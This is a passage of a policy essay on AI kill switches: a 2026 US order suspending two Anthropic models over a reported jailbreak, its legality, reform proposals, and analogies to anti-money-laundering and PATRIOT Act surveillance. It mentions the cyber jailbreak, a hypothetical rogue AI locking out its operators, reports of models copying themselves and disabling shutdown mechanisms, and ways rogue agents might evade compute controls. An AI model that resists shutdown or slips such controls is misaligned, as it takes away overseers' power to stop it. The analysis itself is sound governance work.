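David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, gave the government's side. He said that a "highly credible trusted partner" had demonstrated the jailbreak, that it could turn the model into a cyber weapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. By his account, the export control was a last resort.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes a much smaller problem. The company said the letter gave no details of the security concern and officials had offered only verbal evidence. As Anthropic understood it, the technique was to ask Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the model found a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known, and other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them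 without a jailbreak.

Anthropic also said that people inside and outside the company had tested Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours without finding a "universal" jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities. It doubted that any company could prevent every narrower jailbreak. It argued that if one narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, companies could hardly release new models at all.

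Outsiders can't tell which account is closer to the truth, because the government never officially published the letter and nobody has published an independent check of the jailbreak. Roll Call later reported that the technique also got Fable 5 to show how to exploit the flaws it found, which sounds more serious than Anthropic's first description. Both sides agree that the dispute was about a jailbreak. The government issued the order because it feared what people might do with the model, not because an agent had gone rogue. Anthropic controlled both models and switched them off the same day.

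### Was the order legal?

The government didn't publish its legal reasoning. Rozenshtein (2026) thinks the government most likely relied on the Export Administration Regulations (*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Under their "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. The Commerce Department can also send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately and without public consultation. The department had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but had never used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

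Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, considers three things the order might have been meant to control:

- The weights fit export law best, because they are the technology itself. But Anthropic's customers never receive them. A control on weights would mainly have affected Anthropic's foreign employees, including some who might have been needed to fix the jailbreak.
- Dangerous answers are a harder fit. The regulations cover information needed to develop or use controlled items, and hacking tools can be controlled items, so an answer that helped someone build one might count.
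- Any use of the model by a foreigner is the most doubtful. Export controls have not traditionally applied to foreigners who use American software online. The House passed a bill in January 2026 to extend them to remote access, which suggests that members thought the existing law didn't go that far.

An essay in the Harvard Law Review adds that the letter named the two models but did not refer to particular answers, which makes the second theory harder to use. Rozenshtein considers the government's authority plausible. But he thinks the government would have had to show that Anthropic's safeguards were inadequate to justify cutting off all foreigners, and the two sides disagreed about whether they were.

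Legion LegalTech, an American customer that had built its platform on Fable 5, brought the first legal challenge, suing the government on 23 June. It claimed "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm to its business, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Legion argued that the order went beyond both export law and the president's emergency economic powers, which exclude informational materials. It also relied on the major questions doctrine, under which the government needs clear permission from Congress for decisions of great economic or political importance. Rasser considers this Legion's most consequential argument because the doctrine was central to a February Supreme Court decision against the administration's tariffs.

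Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) reports that the government first authorised a partial return of Mythos 5. On 30 June, 18 days after the order, Lutnick wrote that a licence was "no longer required" for either model, and Anthropic said it would begin restoring access the next day. Lutnick said officials had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026). Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* reports that the company had added more safeguards. Legion then dropped its case before the court had ruled, so it is still unclear whether the government could lawfully do the same again.

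### A power the state needs

Klaassen and Frazier argue that kill switch proposals are dangerously unclear about who decides, what the switch turns off and when using it is justified. The June order was poorly designed on all three points, since the Commerce Secretary made the decision, the order covered two whole models, and no published test determined when it should begin or end.

One response is that governments need this power but should get it from a law with clear criteria. Anthropic itself says the government should be able to block unsafe releases. Two days before the order, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a power to do so that would rely on outside testing and include protection against political favouritism. Rozenshtein argues that if Washington is going to switch advanced models on and off, Congress has to set the standards and the process.

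Martijn Rasser of the think tank Special Competitive Studies Project proposes an independent agency that would review advanced models for 30 days before release. If somebody later reported an acute threat, the agency would have 72 hours to check the claim and could then issue a temporary order. The order would lapse unless the agency followed it with a written decision within 30 days.

The remedy would depend on the danger. A narrow jailbreak might require only a fix and closer monitoring, while a more useful one might require limits on who could use the model. Rasser would allow temporary restrictions on models with high-risk abilities and weak safeguards, and reserve emergency orders for acute threats to national security.

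Seventy-two hours is little time to evaluate a model, but Rasser says the agency would only need to check one specific claim against its earlier tests. He would build the agency around the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body with about 30 staff that has carried out more than 40 evaluations. Equipping the centre properly would cost about $84 million a year, according to an outside estimate.

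| | June 2026 order | AI Kill Switch Act | Rasser's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Commerce Secretary | Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting two other officials | Independent agency |
| What the order can restrict | Foreigners' access to two models, which in practice meant everyone's | Anything from one account to a whole system | Whatever the danger requires, from a fix to an emergency restriction |
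| When it is justified | No published test | After a covered incident | After a 72-hour check of a credible, acute threat |
| When it ends | When the Commerce Secretary withdraws it | No fixed date, but the company can appeal | After 30 days, unless the agency justifies it in writing |

### A power that falls on a disfavoured firm

The June order can also be read as a sign that governments will use such a power for political ends. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March, after the company sought limits on how the military could use its models. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, called Amodei "a liar" with "a god-complex". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with comparable hacking abilities. Adam Thierer, of the R Street Institute think tank, called the order a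 significant step towards politicising AI and centralising control over advanced computing.

None of this proves that the order was retaliation. The openly hostile officials worked at the Pentagon, while the order came from the Commerce Department after a report from Amazon, which is one of Anthropic's main investors and also a competitor. The government lifted the order after 18 days, which does not fit well with a plan to ruin the company, though it could fit a plan to punish it as a warning. Better evidence would be how the department treated another developer whose model had a similar jailbreak.

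Rasser says his argument doesn't depend on the motive. Even if the jailbreak was serious, he argues, a competitor's private report led to a worldwide shutdown without independent confirmation. Critics worry that AI companies would capture the kind of agency he proposes, but he thinks the existing arrangement is worse because the outcome can depend on which chief executive is able to phone a cabinet secretary.

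The AI Kill Switch Act would only partly prevent a repeat. It would set a written test, require a report to Congress and allow a challenge in court. But the president can dismiss the Secretary of Homeland Security and both officials the Secretary would consult. If most large developers eventually have an incident that fits the definition of a loss-of-control scenario, the Secretary could choose which of them to punish. Control over whose models stay online could then help a small group hold on to power.

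The bill also leaves the Commerce Department's export powers unchanged. Its list of covered incidents doesn't include jailbreaks, so DHS would have to argue that a jailbroken model was pursuing a goal its developer didn't intend. If an administration found this too difficult, it could send another export-control letter instead.

### Could someone else use the switch?

Some opponents object to the kill switch itself. The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) describes a hypothetical rogue AI that has attacked air traffic control and locked out the people trying to stop it by changing the passwords on its own servers.

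A built-in off switch could be a security weakness even if the AI never tampered with it. If hospitals, banks and power companies depended on one model, hackers who gained control of its switch could disrupt all of them at once. A forged government order might have the same effect. The White House recognised a similar danger in a national security memorandum in early June. Just Security reports that the memorandum directed agencies to ensure no company or adversary could disable AI systems that agency staff depend on without the federal government's knowledge and approval.

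The weakness the bill would add depends on how the shutdown mechanism is designed. DHS would send its orders to the company and couldn't shut a system down directly. Anthropic could already withdraw two models within hours, so the bill would mostly require a company like that to keep an ability it has. The risk would be greater if DHS required every company to install the same remote mechanism, because one flaw could then expose them all. The bill does require DHS to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure.

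A capable model might also interfere with the switch. Semafor reports that models have tried to copy themselves elsewhere, hide their motives and disable shutdown mechanisms. A switch outside the computers the model can reach, such as one that cuts their power, would be harder to disable, but it wouldn't stop a copy already running elsewhere.

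## What did anti-money-laundering rules achieve, and at what cost?

For decades, banks have had to identify their customers and report suspicious payments. Governments introduced these rules to fight money laundering, which means disguising the source of criminal money so that people can spend it safely. Several proposals for controlling compute borrow from these rules. Egan and Heim call finance the most mature application of know-your-customer (KYC) checks and model their scheme on it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "pause button" that would let governments stop large training runs, and bases its cycle of rules, enforcement and audits partly on anti-money-laundering law.

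A system can be mature without being effective. Egan and Heim themselves mention high costs, years of non-compliance by banks and evasion by customers.

### How the rules grew

The US Congress passed the Bank Secrecy Act in 1970, after hearing that rich people and companies were using secret foreign accounts to get around American law. The Act required banks to keep records of their customers' accounts and transactions, and to report large cash transactions to the government. The Treasury set the reporting threshold at $10,000 in 1972 and has never raised it. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, estimated in *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) that the threshold would have been about $72,880 in 2023 if it had kept up with inflation. That would have cut the number of reports by at least 90% in every year since 2014. Under the current threshold,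 someone who deposits $12,000 in cash from selling a used car triggers a report.

Regulators hardly enforced the law until 1985, when a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston led to a sharp increase in reporting.

In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, didn't protect the bank records of a man suspected of making untaxed whiskey. The Court reasoned that the records belonged to the bank and that he had shared the information voluntarily. The ruling still provides legal support for the whole anti-money-laundering system, although bank records now reveal far more about a person than they did in 1976.

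Judge, a law professor at Columbia, and Kashyap, an economist at the University of Chicago, describe the history since then as a "largely one-way ratchet" in *Anti-Money Laundering* (2024). During the War on Drugs, Congress made money laundering a crime and banned splitting up a transaction to stay below the reporting threshold ("structuring"). In 1990, the Treasury created the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) to collect and analyse the reports. Banks also began filing suspicious activity reports, which they generally must do when they suspect that a transaction of $5,000 or more involves a crime.

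After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the USA PATRIOT Act required banks to verify customers' identities and investigate riskier customers. Banks had fought such duties for years but hardly resisted this time. The government also wanted the system to find money going to terrorists. This is different from detecting money laundering, because terrorists can use small amounts of honestly earned money.

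The G7 countries set up the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989 to promote common anti-money-laundering standards, and it publishes lists of countries that don't apply them properly. Ferwerda (2018) says in *The Effectiveness of Anti-Money Laundering Policy* that practically every country now has a framework based on FATF's 40 recommendations.

American financial firms filed just over 60,000 suspicious activity reports in 1996. In the 2025 fiscal year they filed 4.8 million, along with 21.5 million reports of large cash transactions, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026).

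### The American retreat since 2025

The United States recently loosened its anti-money-laundering rules, which usually only tighten. Criminals often hide behind shell companies, so Congress passed a law in 2021 requiring most small companies to tell FinCEN who their beneficial owners were. FinCEN began collecting the names in January 2024. In March 2025 it exempted about 99% of the companies covered, according to GAO (2026), and in August 2026 it made the exemption permanent. U.S. Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* says FinCEN will delete the information it has collected about Americans. Twenty states and the District of Columbia sued in October to restore the requirement and stop the deletion. Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN's Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule* (2026) says it is unclear whether the deletion has begun.

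FinCEN also proposed in April 2026 that banks concentrate on their riskiest customers. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained that Washington had asked banks to measure success by "the volume of paperwork". In October, FinCEN dropped two proposals on cryptocurrency, according to *Fincen scraps crypto mixer rule built to fight ransomware* (Pape, 2026). One concerned mixers, which pool many people's coins to hide where they came from. The other concerned wallets whose owners hold the keys themselves instead of leaving them with an exchange. An ownerless agent would probably use such a wallet. Law360's *FinCEN Scraps Unpopular Cross-Border Recordkeeping Plan* reports that FinCEN also withdrew a plan to collect identifying information on much smaller international transfers.

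The government has loosened some rules but not all of them. In November, FinCEN proposed that financial firms collect information to verify who owns their business customers, according to EconoTimes' *US Treasury proposes expanded customer checks for financial firms* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026) reports that money transfer and currency exchange firms in some areas near the Mexican border must report cash transactions of as little as $1,000.

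### How many reports do investigators use?

Investigators never look at most of the cash reports that firms file. GAO found that law enforcement agencies had used FinCEN's database to open about 5.4% of the roughly 167 million reports filed from 2014 to 2023. That figure leaves out reports that agencies read in their own systems. GAO counted both kinds of access only for 2023, when agencies opened less than 3% of the ten years' reports.

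Suspicious activity reports do only slightly better. *Getting to Effectiveness* presents a survey of banks' 2017 activity by BPI, which represents large American banks. Banks that kept track said investigators had followed up with them on a median of 4% of their suspicious activity reports and an average of 0.44% of their cash reports. The surveyed banks reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed 640,000 suspicious activity reports. At those rates, 1,000 alerts led to 40 reports and one or two follow-up inquiries. The true rate of use is probably higher, because BPI's members would like to file fewer reports and an investigator can use a report without contacting the bank.

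The agencies that use the reports value them much more than these figures suggest. In a GAO survey of federal investigators and prosecutors, about 72% had used them in existing investigations between 2015 and 2018. FinCEN says the main suspect had at least one report on file in 88.6% of the criminal investigations opened by the tax authority, the IRS, in 2025. That overlap doesn't show that the reports helped, because a restaurant owner who pays in cash every week could have dozens of routine reports.

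How investigations begin is more informative. Firms' reports started 11.7% of the IRS's criminal investigations in 2025, and about nine-tenths of those began with a suspicious activity report. Cash reports started only about 1% of all investigations, even though firms filed more than four of them for every suspicious activity report. Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank that criticises the system, puts the share for cash reports at 9.2%, but FinCEN's 9.2% is their share of the investigations that reports started. Reports based on suspicion, whether raised by a person or a program, were therefore much more useful than automatic reports of everything above a fixed amount. A compute threshold would be the less useful kind of rule because it would also trigger reports at a fixed amount, regardless of suspicion.

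It is also hard to tell how many convictions depended on a report. GAO found in 2022 that law enforcement agencies gave FinCEN little information about how they used reports or what difference the reports made, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Government watchdog* (2022).

### How much criminal money do the rules stop?

In 2011, the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime estimated that authorities seized about 0.2% of the criminal money moving through the financial system. The highest estimate Judge and Kashyap found was 1.1%, from a 2016 Europol report, and they say the anti-money-laundering system performs "abysmally" by this measure.

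The political scientist Ronald Pol reached an even harsher conclusion in *Anti-money laundering* (2020). His figures, which Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021) quotes, are worldwide and annual:

- Criminals receive about $3 trillion.
- Authorities recover about $3 billion of it, or 0.1%.
- Banks and other businesses spend more than $300 billion on compliance, over a hundred times what authorities recover, and pay another $8 billion in penalties.

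Pol warns that the data are poor and that his findings "cannot be definitive". Authorities know roughly how much they seize, but the total amount of criminal money is largely guesswork. The UN's estimate ranged from 2.3% to 5.5% of world GDP. The cost of compliance is uncertain too. A frequently cited survey puts it at $274 billion worldwide in 2022, but the survey comes from LexisNexis, which sells compliance software, and it covers all financial crime, including sanctions. regreport.info's *Report outlines key tools law enforcement using to follow, prosecute money laundering* (2020) cites a more careful but much smaller study by GAO, which estimated that 11 American banks each spent between $14,000 and $21 million in 2018. Small banks generally spent more in proportion to their size.

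Better data would probably still show that authorities seize only a small share of criminal money. Pol's estimate of the total would have to be a hundred times too high for them to be recovering 10%.

The more important objection is that seizures may be the wrong measure. In an earlier paper, *Uncomfortable truths*, Pol himself called the share seized only an interim proxy for effectiveness. If criminals would make $4 trillion without the rules and $3 trillion with them, the rules would prevent $1 trillion of criminal income, even if authorities seized only 0.1% of the remaining $3 trillion. If every dollar of criminal income does a dollar of harm, rules that cost $300 billion would break even by preventing about 9% of the income criminals would otherwise make, but nobody knows whether the rules prevent that much.

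Seizure figures may also leave out later prosecutions. From 2023 to 2025, when an IRS investigation had a report on the main suspect and led to a recommendation to prosecute, the conviction rate was 98% and the average sentence was 42 months. The FBI was able to link 2,795 people convicted in 2025 to reports. Reports are therefore often present in successful cases, but investigators might have won many of those cases without them.

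GAO's *Money Laundering* (1993) says the reporting rules had forced launderers to smuggle cash abroad or use ordinary businesses and financial firms other than banks. This must have cost them something, but it also means the rules moved some of the crime elsewhere.

Judge and Kashyap have no doubt that the system deters some crime. They think that investigators would do worse without it, but that it achieves far less than it could. Their view seems the fairest reading of the evidence. Pol's figures show that authorities recover very little money, but this doesn't prove that the rules achieve almost nothing.

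### Accounts closed and data stolen

A bank can lose far more by keeping a criminal customer than by turning away an honest one. FinCEN imposed over $1.3 billion in penalties in the 2025 fiscal year, most of it on TD Bank. If a small charity's account earns a bank $500 a year but checking its payments to Syria costs $2,000, the bank will want to close the account even when it thinks the charity is honest. Banks have treated whole classes of customers this way, a practice called "de-risking".

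In 2013, Barclays decided to close the accounts of many money transfer firms, including Dahabshiil, which Somalis abroad used to support their families. Somalia had almost no banks, so aid agencies feared that people there would lose income they depended on. Dahabshiil won a temporary injunction and later settled with Barclays. In a 2017 survey by the Charity & Security Network, an advocacy group, about two-thirds of American charities working abroad reported trouble with banks. Delayed transfers were much more common than closed accounts. Migrants may also lack the documents that banks require.

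When a bank closes an account, the customer may never find out why, because banks aren't allowed to reveal that they have filed a suspicious activity report. In September 2026, American regulators clarified that banks may still tell a customer that a closure relates to suspected fraud, as Morrison Foerster explains.

Judge and Kashyap think that effective enforcement, civil liberties and access to financial services unavoidably conflict, but that the current system could improve a lot before it had to sacrifice one for another. They also describe an unintended use of the law in the 1990s, when prosecutors often added money-laundering charges to low-level drug cases, which made the sentences substantially longer.

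The checks also create large stores of personal data. In 2025, criminals bribed customer support agents at Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, and obtained users' contact details, transaction histories and images of identity documents (Geudens, 2026, *How KYC and AML laws fuel identity theft in the AI age*). Coinbase said the theft affected fewer than 1% of its monthly users. Better passwords wouldn't have prevented it, because the agents already had permission to see the data.

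Government records have leaked too. In 2020, journalists obtained more than 2,500 FinCEN documents, most of them suspicious activity reports. More than 460 agencies can search FinCEN's database. In 2026, the Treasury's inspector general found that FinCEN had not met several of its data protection duties, according to FedScoop. Many of the problems concerned its agreements with other agencies.

### What carries over to compute

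Egan and Heim expect their scheme to be cheap because it would cover only a few large developers, who could afford the checks. Pol's figures for compliance costs are a poor guide to the cost of such a small scheme. The banking rules would be a much better guide if the checks also covered everyone who rents a single server.

Evasion of AI controls would probably look similar, with developers splitting up training projects as bank customers split up deposits. AI agents might move to smaller cloud companies, as launderers moved to firms other than banks. Congress made money transfer firms register in 1994, but Judge and Kashyap say the government still supervises them much less effectively than it does banks. Agents could also hide behind shell companies. Researchers posing as customers have found that many firms will sell a shell company without properly checking the buyer's identity.

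If cloud companies faced large fines for serving a rogue agent, they would have the same reason as banks to drop customers who are expensive to check. These might include start-ups in countries with poor company records, or people who pay in cryptocurrency for legitimate reasons.

A fixed compute threshold would also become outdated. Inflation has brought more ordinary transactions above the Treasury's $10,000 threshold. Similarly, developers are using more compute to train ordinary models, so a fixed threshold would cover more of them over time. Better training methods would also allow some dangerous models to stay below it. Egan and Heim want officials to review the threshold regularly, but the Treasury has not changed its own in more than 50 years, although it has had the power to do so.

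In some ways, compute is easier to control than money. An agent that loses its only server stops running, whereas a drug gang can keep operating after a bank closes one of its accounts. An agent also has to keep obtaining compute for as long as it runs, so suppliers have many more chances to notice it than banks have to notice a launderer, who can leave money untouched for years.

The clearest benefit of anti-money-laundering rules is that they help investigators prosecute people. An AI agent with no owner might leave nobody to prosecute, so shutting down its copies would matter more, and a low detection rate would be a bigger problem than it is in banking. If cloud companies found only 1% of the agent's copies, the other 99% could keep multiplying.

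Speed would also matter more for rogue AI than for money laundering. American banks usually have 30 days to file a suspicious activity report after first noticing a problem, which could be far too slow for an agent that copies itself every few days. FinCEN's Rapid Response Program, through which FinCEN asks authorities abroad to freeze stolen money before criminals can move it, might be a better model. In the 2025 fiscal year, its partners froze $182.2 million, about half of the $362.6 million that victims reported.

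## Did anti-terrorism surveillance shrink again after the emergency?

The USA PATRIOT Act, which tightened the rules on banks after September 2001, also made it easier for the US government to collect records and search homes in secret. Only some of these powers shrank again. The government stopped collecting Americans' phone records in bulk in 2015, but secret searches became a routine tool in drug cases. A later programme that collects foreigners' messages has kept growing, even though the law behind it lapsed in June 2026. Powers introduced to stop rogue AI agents could likewise shrink, spread to other uses or keep growing.

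### The ratchet thesis and its critics

In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), the economist Robert Higgs argued that during the two world wars and the Great Depression, the American government grew like a ratchet, which turns in only one direction. After each crisis it gave up some of its new powers, but it kept more than it would have had without the crisis. By then, agencies and businesses that benefited from the powers were defending them, courts had approved them, and the public had got used to them.

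Higgs cared more about the government's authority than about its budget, because a power can go unused for years and still be available. In 1933, for example, President Roosevelt closed the country's banks under a 1917 law against trading with the enemy. Congress rewrote these powers in 1977 but kept a version for peacetime emergencies, which President Trump used in his 2021 order on verifying cloud customers' identities.

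The law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule reject the ratchet thesis in *Terror in the Balance* (2007). They argue that the United States has had so many emergencies that little freedom would be left if each had permanently removed some. People went to prison for criticising the First World War, but American courts would protect the same speech today. They also ask why powers should be so much harder to reduce than to expand, since the people those powers harm can lobby too. If a power does outlast an emergency, they add, it may be because the government learned something useful.

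This last argument means that counting the surviving powers can't settle the dispute. It also matters whether they work.

### Phone records

Section 215 of the Patriot Act let the FBI ask the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court for an order to obtain "any tangible thing" relevant to a terrorism investigation. This court meets in secret and usually hears only from the government. From 2006, the court used section 215 to let the National Security Agency (NSA) collect records of a large share of Americans' phone calls. The records showed who had called whom, when and for how long, but not what they said. The NSA had been collecting them since 2001 on the president's authority alone.

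The NSA's metadata collection was meant to find contacts between known and unknown terrorism suspects, according to the official overview in barnoldlaw's *PCLOB on NSA metadata collection* (2014). The government argued that all the records were relevant because some might be, and the NSA couldn't tell in advance which ones. The court renewed its order about every 90 days, but didn't issue an opinion fully explaining the legal basis until August 2013, after Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, had made the programme public in June.

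In January 2014, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, concluded that the programme went beyond what section 215 allowed, the law firm Hunton reported at the time. beSpacific's *Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board Issues Report* quotes the board, which had seen classified evidence, as finding no threat to the United States in which the programme had "made a concrete difference in the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation". In seven years, the programme had arguably helped to identify one unknown suspect, a San Diego taxi driver who sent money to the Somali group al-Shabaab, and the board thought the FBI might have found him anyway. The board recommended ending the programme, though two of its five members disagreed.

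A year later, the board listed that recommendation as "not implemented", according to Common Dreams (2015), although President Obama could have stopped the collection without Congress. That May, a federal appeals court ruled the programme unlawful, and section 215 expired on 1 June. The next day Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act, which restored section 215 but banned bulk collection from that November.

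Under the programme that replaced bulk collection, phone companies kept the records, and the NSA could request those of a particular suspect, the suspect's contacts and their contacts. The oversight board reported in 2020 that the programme had cost about $100 million over four years and produced 15 intelligence reports. Only two contained information the FBI didn't already have, and one of those led to an investigation.

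The NSA suspended the programme in August 2019 and deleted the records, according to the *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the American intelligence agencies. The programme's legal authority expired in March 2020, along with the Patriot Act version of section 215. For new investigations, the FBI is back to the narrower rules from before 2001. It can seek records only from transport companies, hotels, storage facilities and vehicle rental firms, and it needs specific facts suggesting that the person concerned is a foreign power or an agent of one.

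The law returned almost to where it had started, which counts against the ratchet thesis. But this took 19 years, and the old version still applies to investigations that began before it expired and to offences committed before then. In 2025, three orders aimed at three targets collected 268,369 phone numbers, email addresses and similar identifiers, compared with 5,421 from six orders in 2023. Most of the identifiers presumably belonged to people who had only been in contact with a target.

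The government can also buy some kinds of personal data from commercial brokers. In November 2026, EFF and more than 25 other groups asked Congress to stop these purchases, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

The collection of phone records also counts against Posner and Vermeule's suggestion that powers survive because they are useful. It lasted for over a decade while producing almost nothing, and hardly anybody outside the government could have known.

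### Secret searches

Police with a search warrant normally have to tell the occupant about the search. Section 213 of the Patriot Act let federal agents search a home or business secretly and notify the occupant later, if a judge agreed that immediate notice might, for example, lead a suspect to destroy evidence. Agents can sometimes seize property too, and *The Rapid Rise of Delayed Notice Searches* (Witmer-Rich, 2014) notes that police often make these seizures look like burglaries, perhaps by a rival drug gang.

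James Comey, a former deputy attorney general, said that agents used delayed-notice search warrants only "when it really, really matters". Federal judges issued about 25 of them in 2002 and 5,601 in 2012. In the 2023 fiscal year, agents requested 16,987 and judges refused 73, according to U.S. Courts' *Delayed-Notice Search Warrant Report 2023*.

Very few of the requests concern terrorism. An EFF analysis cited by Common Dreams (2014) found that terrorism accounted for 51 of 11,129 requests in 2013, or about 0.5%. In 2023, drug offences accounted for 72% of the warrants, fraud for 6% and weapons offences for 5%.

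People often cite these numbers as an example of function creep, the use of a power for purposes other than those that justified it, but there are two reasons for caution. Witmer-Rich points out that the totals probably mix secret searches of buildings with location tracking and the collection of emails, so nobody can tell from them whether agents are entering more homes. The totals have also fallen recently. Judging by the shares that U.S. Courts gives for the most common length of delay, judges granted about 19,500 warrants in 2020 and 16,881 in 2023.

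The other difficulty is that section 213 was never limited to terrorism. Agents who use it in drug cases are following the law as Congress wrote it. The Justice Department said in 2004 that the section merely codified a decades-old practice. If so, the emergency didn't create the power, and the power's survival is weak evidence that emergency powers outlast the emergency. Witmer-Rich replies that courts had been applying at least two standards for delayed-notice searches, and Congress chose a less strict one. The change may have been modest, but Congress made it in a law presented as a response to terrorism, and gave it no expiry date.

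Posner and Vermeule could say that secret searches survived because they help the police and a judge approves each one. The published figures can't show whether that is right, because they give the offence and the length of the delay but not whether the search needed to be secret.

### Section 702

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, passed in 2008, replaced temporary legislation that had followed President Bush's secret programme of wiretapping without warrants. It lets intelligence agencies make American communications companies hand over the messages of foreigners abroad, without a separate court order for each target. If a target writes to someone in the United States, the agencies get that message too. The FBI can search its share of the collection for an American's name or email address without a warrant.

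The FBI was far too free in searching Section 702 data for information about Americans. A court opinion released in 2023 showed that it had searched for people arrested during the 2020 racial justice protests and for 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. The FBI cut its searches for Americans by 94% between 2022 and 2025. *FISA Section 702 By The Numbers*, an official summary, lists 119,383 in 2022, 57,094 in 2023, 5,518 in 2024 and 7,413 in 2025.

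Congress renewed section 702 for two years in April 2024. It made the FBI's tighter internal rules legally binding and banned most searches meant only to find evidence of a crime. The House rejected a warrant requirement in a 212–212 tie. More than half of the fall in searches had happened before the law passed, so the law can't have caused all of it. The FBI had been changing its procedures under criticism from the surveillance court, while Congress was deciding whether to let the power expire.

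ODNI also reports that from 2023 through 2025 the FBI opened no criminal investigations based on section 702 data into Americans who weren't considered national security threats. By that measure, section 702 shows none of the drift into ordinary policing that critics see in secret searches.

The collection itself has grown, however. The estimated number of foreign targets rose 30%, from 268,590 in 2023 to 349,823 in 2025. The 2024 law also allowed the agencies to collect intelligence about international drug trafficking. The surveillance court rejected the government's first plan for doing so in February 2025, because the NSA's and CIA's rules didn't explicitly include a stricter test for information about Americans. It approved a revised plan in April.

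### The lapse of 2026

The two-year renewal was due to expire on 20 April 2026. President Trump wanted another 18 months, but the House rejected both that and a five-year renewal, according to New Hampshire Public Radio (2026), and Congress extended the law only until the end of the month. On 29 April, the House passed a three-year renewal by 235 votes to 191. The bill would have toughened criminal penalties for abuse and required the FBI to provide written statements about searches involving Americans, according to ABC News' *House passes 3-year FISA reauthorization that will face challenges in the Senate* (2026). The next day, both chambers approved a six-week extension instead.

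Democratic support for section 702 then collapsed after Trump chose Bill Pulte, a mortgage official and loyalist, to lead ODNI temporarily, according to *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026). On 11 June, the House rejected a further extension of about three weeks by 218 votes to 198 (Recording Law, *FISA Section 702 Lapses for the First Time After House Vote*, 2026). Section 702 lapsed the following night, for the first time since it was enacted in 2008.

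The collection continued anyway, because the surveillance court approves it for a year at a time and had last done so in March. Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that existing orders remain in force until they expire, so companies must keep handing over messages until 17 March 2027. Yahoo refused to comply during a similar gap in 2008, and the court ordered it to, according to the Brennan Center, a legal advocacy group that wants stronger limits on section 702.

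After March, the government would generally need a court order for each target. But shortly before the lapse, the Republican chairs of two Senate committees asked the administration to draft an executive order, if necessary, to fill the gap.

Supporters in both parties want to renew section 702 before the new Congress takes over in January, possibly by adding it to the annual defence bill. In mid-November, negotiators had still not decided whether to do so. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, says that anything passed next year will be "a very different 702" (Baratta, 2026, *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*). Senator Ron Wyden, who wants major reforms before any renewal, told Sledge that he had never felt so close to getting them.

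Posner and Vermeule have a better case here than with phone records. The government says section 702 contributes to over 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing (McDaniel, 2026, *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*). Officials want to keep the power, and the figure doesn't show what they could have learned in other ways, but the programme is unlikely to be as useless as the phone records. Its value for watching foreigners is a separate matter from the FBI's searches for Americans. The FBI cut those searches by 94% while the government went on calling section 702 indispensable, which suggests that many were unnecessary.

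### Why some powers shrank

| | Bulk phone records | Secret searches | Section 702 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expiry date | Yes | No | Yes |
| What the public knew | Almost nothing until the 2013 leak | Yearly totals that mix different kinds of search | Detailed yearly figures, mostly since the 2013 leaks |
| Courts | Secret approval from 2006, then an appeals court ruled against it in 2015 | Most courts have upheld them | Yearly approval, with criticism of the FBI's searches |
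| Independent review | The oversight board recommended ending it in 2014 | Nothing comparable | The board found it valuable but wanted more protection for Americans |
| Result | Ended in 2015 | Routine in drug cases | Far fewer FBI searches, more foreign targets |

Expiry dates seem to have helped most, but only once legislators knew what they were voting on. Congress renewed section 215 several times while the phone programme was secret. After the leak, the expiry date gave opponents a chance to block renewal. The power to conduct secret searches has had no expiry date. Congress has required statistics on these searches since it renewed the Patriot Act in the mid-2000s, and the figures have occasionally embarrassed the government but haven't forced anyone to act.

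The courts did better when they heard from both sides. The surveillance court approved the phone programme for years after hearing only from the government, while an appeals court ruled against the programme in a lawsuit brought by the American Civil Liberties Union. This counts against Posner and Vermeule's view that judges should largely defer to the executive in an emergency. Deference may make sense for the first few weeks, when officials know more than anyone else, but it is harder to defend after seven years.

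The oversight board provided evidence about whether the programme worked, which courts usually don't. But it can only make recommendations, and a president can weaken it. Trump dismissed its three Democratic members in January 2025, leaving only one of its five seats filled.

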